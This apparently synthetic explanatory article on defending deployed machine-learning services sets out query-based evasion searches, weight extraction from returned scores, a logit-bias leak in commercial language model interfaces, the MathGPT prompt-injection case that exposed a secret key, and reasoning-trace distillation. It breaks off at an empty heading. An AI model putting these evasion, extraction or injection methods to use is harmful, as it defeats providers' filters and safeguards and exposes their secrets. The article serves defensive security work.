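# Reducing the attack surface of deployed machine learning systems

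## How attackers probe a machine learning service

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that training has fitted to examples. Many companies run such models on their own computers and offer them as a service. A customer sends an input over the internet, such as a photograph, a question or a file that may contain a virus, and receives an answer. An input and its answer together make one query. Most customers send queries because they want the answers, but some probe the model, which means they send queries to find out how it behaves so that they can fool it, copy it or get round its restrictions.

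Attackers can probe a machine learning service without breaking into it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the interface such a service depends on also exposes it, because anyone who can buy answers can study them. A provider cannot remove the interface and still have a product, but it can decide what the interface accepts, what it returns, who may use it and how often. Reducing a deployed model's attack surface consists mostly of making these decisions.

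### The attack surface and the path of a request

An attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can send something into a system or get something out of it. The term comes from ordinary software security. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing) compared versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack rather than bugs, as earlier practice had. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) then defined the term in a way that engineers can apply to source code. Entry points are the routines through which data enters the system from outside, and exit points are the routines through which it leaves. Channels are the connections an outsider uses, such as a network socket. The definition also includes stored items, such as files, cookies and database records, that both the system and an outsider can reach.

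Simply counting these would mislead because some matter far more than others, so Manadhata and colleagues weighted each one by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort of getting the access rights to use it. A large total means that an attacker who finds a bug will probably need less effort to exploit it and will do more harm. It does not mean that the code has many bugs.

A request to a service that screens uploaded pictures for banned content arrives over an encrypted web connection, which is the channel, and carries a key that identifies an account. The service checks the key and may count the request against a quota. Input processing then decodes the file and resizes the picture. The model computes a score for each possible label, such as 0.97 for "banned" and 0.03 for "allowed". Output processing turns the scores into the response, which may be the label alone or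 the label with its scores. Finally, the service writes the query to a log. The routine that writes the log is an exit point under the 2007 definition, which is easy to forget because the provider also needs the log to notice an attack. A chatbot's requests follow the same path with text in place of pictures, and a chatbot that reads web pages or runs code has further entry points.

Attackers on ordinary software such as a mail server typically send malformed data that triggers a programming error, whereas an attacker on the picture filter can learn what the attack requires by sending valid pictures and receiving correct answers. Access often costs no more than the price of an account, so the effort depends mostly on the number of queries.

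### What attackers want

Some attackers alter an input so that the model misjudges it, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and its use against a deployed model evasion. Much of the research concerns mathematically optimised alterations, but attackers in the field often use simpler methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation.

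Some attackers try to copy the model itself, which is called model extraction. They send many inputs, collect the answers and train a substitute model on the pairs. Zhao and colleagues describe a loop in which the attacker uses each round of answers to choose the next inputs, and so needs fewer inputs overall. They use the term "fidelity" for how closely the substitute matches the original. Attackers usually copy language models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The copying campaigns of 2026 relied on this method.

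A copy also helps with evasion, because the attacker can study it unobserved. MITRE, an American non-profit, describes a 2019 case in *ATLAS* (2020), its regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at Silent Break Security built an imitation of Proofpoint's email filter, learned from it which messages would score well, and wrote malicious emails that got past the live filter.

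The remaining aim is to get around a model's safeguards, and it mostly concerns models that generate text. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) defines a jailbreak as an input that makes a model do what its safety rules forbid. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a model processes, so that the model follows them against the intention of the application's developer. MITRE gives the example of MathGPT, a public website that used the language model GPT-3 to turn mathematical questions into Python code and then ran the code. In January 2023, a user tried several ways of overriding the site's instructions until the model produced code that revealed the site's secret key for GPT-3, which he could have used to exhaust the site's query budget. The site's operators responded by filtering certain prompts and replacing the key.

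NIST AI 100-2, last revised in March 2025, gives the official names. Evasion is an "integrity violation". Model extraction is a "privacy compromise", a heading that covers the secrecy of both the model and its training data. Jailbreaks come under "misuse violations", a heading used only in the generative AI half of the taxonomy. Prompt injection appears under all of these headings and also under "availability breakdown", the disruption of a service for its other users. The taxonomy also lists other uses of queries, such as finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

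### White-box and black-box access

An attacker's method depends on what they know about the system. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as someone with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and works through the same interface as everyone else, which makes black-box attacks the most practical. Grey-box attacks fall in between. In an example from MITRE's catalogue, researchers at the security company Kaspersky evaded one of the firm's own malware detectors without seeing the model, because they knew which features of a file it received.

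An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, can find adversarial examples almost routinely. Given a picture x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a small change δ that makes the loss ℓ(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible, where f is the model and the loss measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker uses the weights to compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. The attacker moves each pixel slightly in that direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the model's label changes. All of this happens on the attacker's own machine, so the provider doesn't see it.

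This is one reason to keep the weights on the provider's servers. MITRE warns that putting models on customers' devices can enlarge the attack surface. It suggests computing the features in the cloud as well, which would have blocked the Kaspersky attack route. Without access to the weights, an outsider has to work without the gradient or estimate it from the model's answers.

### A search that uses scores

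Suppose that the picture filter returns its score for "banned", and that an attacker wants a banned picture to pass while it still looks the same. One approach would be to change a single colour value, see how the score moves, and do the same for every other value. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so each step would cost thousands of queries. A method known as NES, for natural evolution strategies, gets a rougher estimate for much less:

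1. Make n copies of the picture and add a different pattern of faint random noise to each. Write δᵢ for the i-th pattern and σ for its strength.
2. Send all the copies and note the score s that comes back for each.
3. Multiply each pattern by the score its copy received, and average: g = (1/nσ) Σ s(x + σδᵢ) δᵢ. Patterns that raised the score count for more in this sum than patterns that lowered it, so g points roughly towards a higher score.
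4. Change the picture slightly in the opposite direction, and trim the result so that no pixel has moved further from the original than a fixed limit.
5. Start again from the new picture, and stop when the label changes to "allowed".

No single answer in this procedure looks like a leak. One noisy copy might score 0.971 and another 0.966, and the search combines such differences across many copies and steps. At 50 copies per step and 100 steps, it would take 5,000 queries.

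### A search that uses only labels

If the filter returns only "banned" or "allowed", faint noise almost never changes the answer, so the method above has nothing to average. To get around this, an attacker can use the Boundary Attack, which starts with a picture that the filter already allows, perhaps of something unrelated, and gradually brings it closer to the banned one without changing the label.

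*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes an attack that alternates between two moves. The inward move takes the current picture x′ a small fraction ε of the way towards the banned picture x, to x′ + ε(x − x′). The attacker keeps the new picture only if the filter still allows it. At ε = 0.01, about 69 successful moves halve the remaining distance. Before long the picture lies just on the allowed side of the filter's boundary, and further inward moves fail. The attacker then makes a sideways move, in a random direction at right angles to the line between the two pictures, and again keeps the result only if the filter allows it. Sideways moves follow the boundary to places nearer the banned picture, where inward moves succeed again. The attacker ends up with a picture that a person takes for the banned one but that the filter allows.

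NES can also work from labels alone, but it needs more queries. To estimate each missing score, the attacker sends 50 slightly different versions of a copy and uses the share that receives a given label. Chen and colleagues ran both attacks on a classifier of small photographs in ten categories. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen label without changing any colour value by more than 5 per cent of its range. Both always succeeded, with the Boundary Attack needing 14,720 queries on average and NES 325,200. In its standard settings, NES sends 50 versions of each of 4 copies at every step, or 200 queries, so its average corresponds to about 1,600 steps. If the service had returned scores, one query would have replaced each set of 50. But the Boundary Attack also used only labels and needed less than a twentieth as many queries as NES. Hiding the scores therefore increases the number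 of queries an attacker needs, by a factor that depends on the best label-only method the attacker knows.

These query counts have also fallen since. Chen and colleagues tested the original Boundary Attack and noted that versions needing fewer queries already existed. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Counts from different experiments are not exactly comparable, because searching for one particular wrong label within a tight limit takes more queries than searching for any wrong label. Still, a provider who bases a query limit on the 2019 figures would set it too high.

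### Why the queries are many and alike

The searches need many queries because each answer contains little information. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, and the attacker is looking for a direction in a space of thousands of pixel values. A score carries more, but it describes only one point, so the attacker can't tell from a single score which direction to move in.

The queries resemble one another because what the attacker learns about the boundary at one picture holds only near that picture. The noisy copies therefore have to stay close to the current picture, and each new picture has to stay close to the last. A log of the attack would contain thousands of near-duplicates, which few ordinary customers have reason to send. Attackers can try to disguise the pattern by spacing the copies more widely, but this also makes their estimates worse.

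In model extraction, an attacker tries to copy a model and wants answers from across the range of inputs it handles. The queries should therefore differ from one another, and a check for near-duplicates may find nothing. A high volume of queries or an unusual mix of topics is more likely to reveal the attack.

### Queries needed and queries available

An attack by probing is feasible when it needs no more queries than the attacker can make undetected. Chen and colleagues measure the attacker's effort in accounts, assuming that each requires a payment card, a phone number or a fee to open and that the provider closes it on detecting an attack. The attacker's query limit is then the number of accounts times the queries each can send before the provider closes it. In the researchers' experiment, the average Boundary Attack takes 15 accounts if each lasts for 1,000 queries and 295 if each lasts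 for 50.

A defender can raise N or lower U. Less informative answers raise N because the attacker needs more queries to learn the same amount. Restricting inputs also raises N. For instance, resizing or compressing every picture destroys much of the faint noise on which the search depends. Training can make the model harder to fool, so that small changes fail and the search takes longer or finds nothing. Usage limits and detection lower U.

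The 2026 edition of ATLAS lists a countermeasure for each point a request passes through. Its terminology distinguishes predictive AI, which sorts or scores inputs, from generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures.

| Point on the path | Mitigation in the catalogue | Effect on probing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account | Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production | Ties queries to a verified identity |
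| Account | Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate | Lowers U |
| Input processing | Predictive AI Input Restoration | Raises N by disrupting small changes |
| Input processing | Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection | Blocks suspicious inputs, or lowers U by spotting query patterns |
| Model | Predictive AI Model Hardening | Raises N |
| Output processing | Predictive AI Output Obfuscation | Raises N |
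| Input and output | Generative AI Guardrails | Blocks single prompts or answers |
| Log | AI Telemetry Logging | Supplies the record that detection needs |

In its entry on query limits, MITRE also tells providers to watch for attackers who spread requests over many sources, rotate accounts or use stolen credentials, all of which raise U again. It adds that limits may not stop attacks that need few requests or were prepared on an offline model. A transfer attack, built on a different model and then sent to the target, can reduce N to one. So can a published jailbreak or a phishing page with a blurred logo. A quota does almost nothing against these attacks, so the defence has to come from a check on each exchange or from the model itself.

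## Limiting the scores and other numbers a service returns

During output processing, the provider decides how much of the model's calculation to return. The picture filter could return "banned" alone, "banned" with a score of 0.97, or "banned" with the same score to sixteen digits. Customers can use scores to decide, for example, which doubtful cases to send to a human reviewer. But a precise score also gives information about the model's weights, and for a simple model a few dozen scores are enough to calculate every weight.

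### Recovering a model by solving equations

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated this on logistic regression, a simple and very common method for sorting inputs into two classes. The model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

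f(x) = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A model with d features has d weights w and one bias β, so an attacker has d + 1 unknowns to find. If the service returns the score p, inverting σ gives w·x + β = ln(p/(1 − p)). The attacker knows x and p, so this is a linear equation in the unknowns. Any d + 1 queries give enough equations to solve for them, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

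Take a model with two features, weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5. The attacker knows none of these numbers and sends three inputs:

| Input | Score returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.50 | β = 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.50 | w₁ + β = 2.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.50 | w₂ + β = −0.50 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and the attacker now has the whole model.

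Tramèr and colleagues copied a set of two-class models using 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At Google's prices in 2016, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so training a model on more records does not make it more expensive to copy. The attacker can also choose all the inputs in advance and send them in a single batch, so the provider sees no gradual search.

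The method extends to models with more classes and to small neural networks. The equations for these models can't be solved directly, so the attacker fits the unknowns numerically. Copying one network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96 per cent of test inputs. The researchers also attacked live services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

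Precise scores also expose decision trees, which sort an input through a series of branching tests instead of using equations. Each end point of the tree has its own confidence value, which can identify that end point if the service reports it with enough digits. The attacker changes one feature at a time and watches for the value to change, which reveals where the tree branches. Extracting a tree with 26 end points from the BigML service took 1,150 queries.

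An attacker who copies a model can use the copy to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. A known attack on a face recognition model reconstructed one person's face in about 20,600 queries, so reconstructing all 40 people's faces would have taken around 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues instead used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then reconstructed the faces from the copy without querying the original again.

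### How much rounding helps

Rounding the scores is an obvious remedy. To one decimal place, the three scores in the example become 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the same calculation gives weights of about (1.79, −0.81) and a bias of 0.41. These are between 10 and 19 per cent too small in magnitude. Because all three shrink in similar proportions, the copy's labels are less affected than its weights. The original model changes its label along the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5, and the copy does so along x₂ = 2.21x₁ + 0.5.

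The attacker can also recover the precision lost to rounding. A rounded score of 0.6 means that the true score lies between 0.55 and 0.65, which puts the bias between 0.20 and 0.62. If the attacker slowly raises the first feature from zero, the returned score jumps from 0.6 to 0.7 at about x₁ = 0.06, where the true score is 0.65. This gives the attacker an exact equation again. Repeatedly halving the search interval locates the jump to one part in a thousand in about ten queries. Rounding therefore multiplies the number of queries needed for each equation by about ten in this example, but the equations still have the same solution.

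In 2016, Amazon returned scores with 16 significant digits and BigML returned scores with five decimals. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded scores to four or five decimals, their attack on multi-class models worked as well as before. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than the best attack that used labels alone, even without searching for inputs where the rounded score jumps. Rounding protected decision trees better because the attack uses scores to tell a tree's leaves apart, and rounding gave some leaves the same score. Rounding to three or four decimals was enough to spoil the attack on most of the trees.

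Rounding also hinders the score-based search for adversarial examples. If two noisy copies of a picture score 0.971 and 0.966, the service returns 0.97 for both, so the attacker has to use stronger noise or more copies.

A label is a score rounded to 0 or 1. The only jump left is at a score of 0.5, where w·x + β = 0. An attacker who locates it learns the dividing line but not the scale of the weights. For example, a model with weights (4, −2) and bias 1 would return the same labels as the one above. Not knowing the scale hardly matters to an attacker who only wants free labels or wants to know what will get past a filter.

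When a service returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries to copy a two-class model, 50 times as many as with scores. Multi-class models took 26,000 queries, 100 times as many as with scores. Small neural networks took 108,200 on average, for a copy that agreed with the original on 99.16 per cent of test inputs. Even 108,200 queries would have cost only about $11 at the price Amazon then charged, a hundredth of a cent per prediction.

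### A leak in commercial language models

Large language models have too many weights to solve for all of them this way. In 2024, however, researchers used the numbers returned by commercial interfaces to calculate one layer of weights exactly. The providers have since changed those interfaces so that the attack no longer works, but it shows that two options that each look harmless can leak weights when combined.

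A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector, and multiplies this by a matrix W to get a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. W has one row per token but only h columns, and the vocabulary is much larger than h. The LLaMA models, for instance, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h between 4,096 and 8,192.

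*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) exploited this shape. In a model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, every list of five logits is a mixture of the same two columns of W. Once an attacker has seen two different lists, each further list is a combination of those two. In a real model, the attacker collects logit lists for many random prompts, stacks them into a matrix and counts how many are independent. The count stops rising at h. Because computers round their numbers, the researchers looked for a sudden drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came almost exactly at that number. On GPT-2 Small, the method found 757 instead of 768 and seemed to fail, until the researchers discovered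 that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

From the same stack of logits, the attacker can also recover the last layer's weight matrix W, up to multiplication by an unknown invertible h × h matrix G. Replacing W with W·G and each hidden vector v with G⁻¹·v gives the same logits, so no amount of output can distinguish W from W·G.

No commercial service returned complete logit lists. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it had a second option, the logit bias, with which a customer could add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. Customers used it to encourage or forbid particular words. A log-probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every token, so when two log-probabilities from one response are subtracted, that term cancels. If R is the likeliest token and the user adds a large bias B to token i, then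 i enters the top five, and

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

where z is the original logit and y the returned log-probability. Each query gave four logits relative to R. By working through the tokens in groups of four, an outsider could assemble the list that the interface was supposed to hide.

OpenAI gave permission for the test and confirmed the sizes that the researchers found:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
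| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues did not publish the sizes of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same leak and estimated the size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000. It also described uses that customers might welcome, such as checking whether a provider has changed a model.

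The hidden size gives some indication of a model's total size, which providers keep secret, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer and no obvious way to recover the layer before it. They were mainly worried that an outsider could recover any exact weights at all.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before publication. Carlini and colleagues discuss several possible fixes. A provider can remove the logit bias, or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, which preserves some of its uses. It can refuse requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI had already made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt. A provider can also pad the last layer with fake dimensions so that the model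 looks wider than it is.

Hiding the log-probabilities while still letting users set the logit bias is a weak defense. Without log-probabilities, the researchers' best attack raised and lowered the bias until the chosen token changed, much like the search for jumps in a rounded score. It needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the original attack's quarter of a query, but still recovered the logits to 18 bits of precision. Removing the bias matters more than hiding the log-probabilities, because the bias let an outsider measure any token they chose.

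### What language model interfaces return today

Some services still return log-probabilities. Google officially introduced them for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presents them as a way for developers to see why a model chose one word over another. The response covers the chosen token and its top alternatives, and the documentation of LangChain, a third-party library, gives the permitted number of alternatives as 1 to 20. A customer who can see only the most likely tokens, and cannot make others appear, has no direct way to assemble the full list of logits. However, Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature (which controls how random the output is), might leak the same information.

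OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page says that models may not all support the same parameters, particularly newer reasoning models. A security review therefore has to cover each model and each interface separately.

These restrictions have affected developers. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reports that requests with log-probabilities hit a daily limit after three calls. In another thread, *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a developer who had relied on them for almost a year complains that access is intermittent. A third user, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, found that a newer Google interface lacks the setting. These are individual complaints and do not establish Google's policy, but they suggest how customers are affected when a provider withdraws a number they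 rely on.

### The steps from full scores to labels

A provider can reduce its numerical output in stages.

| Output | Cost to legitimate users | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All scores at full precision | None | Solve for the weights of simple models; follow tiny changes in a score |
| Scores for the top few options | Little, unless they need rare options | Use the visible scores in the same way |
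| Rounded scores | Little at two decimals, if they only sort cases into likely and doubtful | Work with more queries or stronger noise |
| Label only | They lose rankings and can't set their own threshold | Trace the boundary, or train a copy on the labels |

Returning only the top few scores helps most when there are many labels. In a filter with two labels, returning only the top score hides nothing, because the scores add up to 1 and anyone who sees 0.97 can work out that the other is 0.03.

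Returning only labels protects less against copying than the 2016 figures suggest. Those figures compare attacks that solve equations using the scores with attacks that use only labels. Most attackers on larger models instead train a substitute on the service's answers, and labels work nearly as well as scores for this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, let an attacker copy a picture classifier with 100 categories and 64.0 per cent accuracy, using 25,000 pictures similar to its training data. A copy trained on scores reached 61.0 per cent accuracy, and one trained on labels reached 60.5 per cent.

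An attacker doesn't need suitable pictures, because some attacks generate their own inputs. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on a small network that sorted photographs into ten categories with 94.9 per cent accuracy. An attack that used the network's scores produced a copy with 87.4 per cent accuracy from 20 million queries, and one that used only its labels reached 84.7 per cent from 8 million. With 100 categories, the label-only attack did better than the score-based one, at 72.6 per cent against 58.7, with a twentieth of the queries. These results show that a provider can't count on making copying harder by removing the scores. They don't show that labels are more informative than scores, because the two attacks use different algorithms.

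These copies imitate the original model's behaviour but do not reproduce its weights. Researchers can recover the weights of some small networks almost exactly from precise outputs, but Carlini and colleagues explain that those methods fail on production language models because these are far larger, take tokens as input and return numbers of limited precision. Coarser output helps most against exact recovery. Chen and colleagues showed experimentally that, against evasion, it only increases the number of queries an attacker needs.

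### Distorting the scores on purpose

A provider who wants to keep selling scores can alter them so they stay useful to customers but mislead anyone who trains a copy on them. Suppose the picture filter computes 0.97 for "banned" and 0.03 for "allowed", but returns 0.55 and 0.45. A customer who reads only the label still gets "banned", but a copy trained on these scores learns that the picture was borderline.

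Prediction poisoning applies this idea systematically. It alters the scores, within a limit on the total change, to push a copy's weights in the wrong direction during training. When Cheng and colleagues tested it on the ten-category task, the service's accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The accuracy of the copy trained on scores fell from 87.4 to 78.1 per cent, but that of the copy trained on labels fell only from 84.7 to 84.1 per cent, which is within the experiment's margin of error. The defence preserves the top label for the customer's benefit, so an attacker can get round it by ignoring the scores.

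Adaptive misinformation gives misleading answers to inputs that don't resemble the model's training data, on the assumption that attackers trying to copy the model lack suitable inputs. Cheng and colleagues object that modern models learn from broad public data, which attackers can collect too. Honest customers with unusual inputs would also get worse answers. ModelGuard, a 2024 method, limits how much information the altered scores carry about the true ones, to resist attackers who try to undo the distortion.

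MISLEADER, the defence that Cheng and colleagues propose, replaces the served model with one trained to be hard to copy. During training, a simulated attacker repeatedly learns to imitate the new model on cropped, recoloured and distorted versions of the training pictures. The new model is adjusted to keep two quantities in balance:

(difference from the original model on normal data) − λ × (difference from its best imitator on altered data)

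Training minimizes this total, and λ sets how much weight the defender gives to hindering the imitator. The provider trains three such models with different architectures and returns the average of their scores, because copies work best when their architecture matches the original's.

On the ten-category task, MISLEADER reduced the accuracy of the copy trained on scores from 87.4 to 40.7 per cent, and of the copy trained on labels from 84.7 to 71.0 per cent. The service's own accuracy rose slightly, from 94.9 to 95.5 per cent, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to averaging several models. The defence requires more computing, since the provider has to train three models and run all of them for each query. A copy with 71 per cent accuracy may still be useful to someone. More importantly, the tests used standard attack methods, so the results apply to attackers who don't know about the defence.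 The researchers leave attackers who adapt to it for future work.

Wang and colleagues tested Caliber against an attacker who knows the defence. Caliber adds random noise to the logits before the service computes the scores, but only for accounts the provider already suspects. The provider chooses how much accuracy a suspected account should keep. The same amount of noise might ruin one model and barely affect another, so Caliber scales the noise to the typical gap between a model's highest and second-highest logits. Across 25 combinations of image classifiers and data sets, the resulting accuracy differed from the target by 1.1 per cent on average.

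When the target was set to three quarters of normal accuracy, the 100-category classifier's accuracy dropped from 64.0 to 47.2 per cent. The accuracy of a copy with the same architecture dropped from 61.0 to 50.2 per cent, leaving it more accurate than the service it copied. Training on thousands of different noisy answers averages away some of the noise. A legitimate customer flagged by mistake would see every wrong answer without the benefit of this averaging. At the mildest setting, where the service kept 95 per cent of its accuracy, the copies lost almost no accuracy.

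The same experiment on language models used multiple-choice questions. Of the three smaller models that learned from the noisy scores, two gained nothing and the smallest improved by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 7.0 without noise. The test covers only the scores for answer letters, and freely written text needs different methods.

An attacker who knows about the noise can send the same input M times and average the answers, which divides the variance of the noise by M. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a single input, no other way of combining M answers has a smaller worst-case error. In their experiment, the copy's accuracy rose from 50.0 per cent with one query per picture to 56.9 with four and 60.4 with sixteen, compared with 60.5 for a copy made without the defence. With Caliber in place, an attacker therefore needs about 16 times as many queries to make a copy that is about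 as accurate as one made without it.

The provider can defeat plain repetition by deriving the noise from the input, so that the same picture always receives the same noise. Sixteen repeats then brought the copy to only 50.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still send slightly altered versions of each picture, which each get fresh noise, but this takes more effort and fills the log with near-duplicates. They describe Caliber as a way to make attacks harder and recommend combining it with limits on query volume. Its value also depends on how well the provider identifies suspicious accounts.

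### Outputs that are easy to overlook

A provider that limits scores may still return other details that help an attacker. In 2016, BigML's responses listed the features that the decision tree had tested for each input. Customers could also leave features blank. The tree then stopped at the first test that needed a missing feature, and the list named that feature. Tramèr and colleagues used this to reconstruct trees from the top down. For one tree trained on tax data, it reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. The fix is to drop the list and reject incomplete inputs.

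Response time is also an output that can leak information. Many language model services keep a prompt cache, which stores the work done on the beginning of a prompt so that the next request with the same beginning runs faster. If all customers share one cache, an outsider can infer from a fast response that somebody else recently sent the same text, which might be confidential instructions or part of a private document. A provider can prevent this by giving each customer organisation a separate cache, although the service then has to repeat some work.

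Timing can also reveal facts about the model. Zhao and colleagues list cache timing among the ways to extract models that run on local devices. An attacker with a program on the same server as a language model can work out the sizes of all its hidden layers, according to earlier research that Carlini and colleagues cite. Carlini and colleagues assume in their own analysis that the attacker learns nothing from timing, so a provider who closes the leak they found still has to check for timing leaks.

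Fine-tuning services let customers train a model further on their own examples, and they usually report the loss during training. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the example's answer. A loss of 0.105 on a one-token answer means that the model gave that token a probability of 0.9. The fine-tuning interface can therefore reveal probabilities that the provider has removed from the ordinary interface. Reporting only a rounded average over many examples withholds most of this information while still letting customers see whether the loss is falling.

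## Protecting text answers and hidden reasoning from copying

A language model service that returns no scores at all still returns text, and text is enough to train another model. An attacker who uses distillation trains a copy, called the student, to make the service's answers likely. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the training reduces

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

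where θ stands for the student's weights. Every token acts as the label for one prediction, so an answer of 500 tokens supplies 500 of them. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry up to 15 bits, compared with one for a label from the picture filter, although most words in a sentence are fairly predictable and carry much less. The provider can't round text the way it rounds a score, because customers pay for the exact words.

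Some distillation is legitimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an association of AI developers, notes that developers authorise it to make smaller versions of their own models or to adapt models to fields such as the life sciences. The brief focuses on unauthorised copies that have the original's abilities but lack its safety measures. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post of November 2026, gives the example of a student model that learns cybersecurity skills from another model and then helps with attacks that the original would have refused.

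### Why attackers want the reasoning

Many current models write out their working before they answer, and the large commercial providers withhold this text or show only a summary. Suppose a user asks for the sum of the whole numbers up to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 2,000. The hidden reasoning might start from the total of 5,050, subtract 2,550 for the even numbers and 1,050 for the multiples of 5, then add back 550 for the multiples of 10, which were subtracted twice. It might also contain a false start and a check. A student model trained on this reasoning sees a method that works on other problems, rather than just one number. An answer with an explanation teaches it more than the number but less than the full reasoning, because the explanation usually leaves out the mistakes and how the original model found them.

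Anthropic considers transcripts of this kind the most valuable data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that later targeted Claude's reasoning traces.

OpenAI tested how much a teacher model's exact reasoning adds to a student model's training. It started several training runs from the same pretrained student, using the teacher's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity as training data. One group of students learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer normally sees. The other group had the teacher's exact reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning (direct training on the examples), the students with exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity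 benchmarks.

The results became mixed after OpenAI added some reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the exact traces gave an advantage only at the largest amount of computing tested, and that the other students performed better with less computing. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* also limits the remaining advantage to higher amounts of computing. Reinforcement learning may let a student learn through its own attempts part of what it would have learned from the traces.

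OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive skills. That seems fair for a copier who only fine-tunes, or who has the compute to run the student at length on each problem. But the study measured what exact traces add to the visible text, and a student can learn a good deal from the visible text alone. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that students reasoned substantially better after training on artificial traces reconstructed from answers and summaries.

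### How encrypted reasoning blocks work

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's program resends the whole conversation with each new message. For the model to continue an earlier line of thought, what is sent must include its earlier reasoning. This matters most for agents, which are models that work through a long task by calling tools such as a search engine. An agent that lost its reasoning after every call would have to keep reconstructing its plan.

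Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt the reasoning and return it to the customer's program as an unreadable block, instead of storing it on their own servers. The program sends the block back with the next request, and the service decrypts it and adds the reasoning to the model's input. The provider therefore doesn't have to keep a growing archive of traces for conversations that may never resume.

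The blocks use authenticated encryption, which hides the reasoning and lets the service detect changes to it. Each block contains the ciphertext and a tag, a short check value that only someone with the secret key can compute. If a customer alters even one character of the block, the tag no longer matches and the service can reject the block. Without the tag, customers could steer the model by altering its recorded reasoning.

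### Blocks that worked in the wrong place

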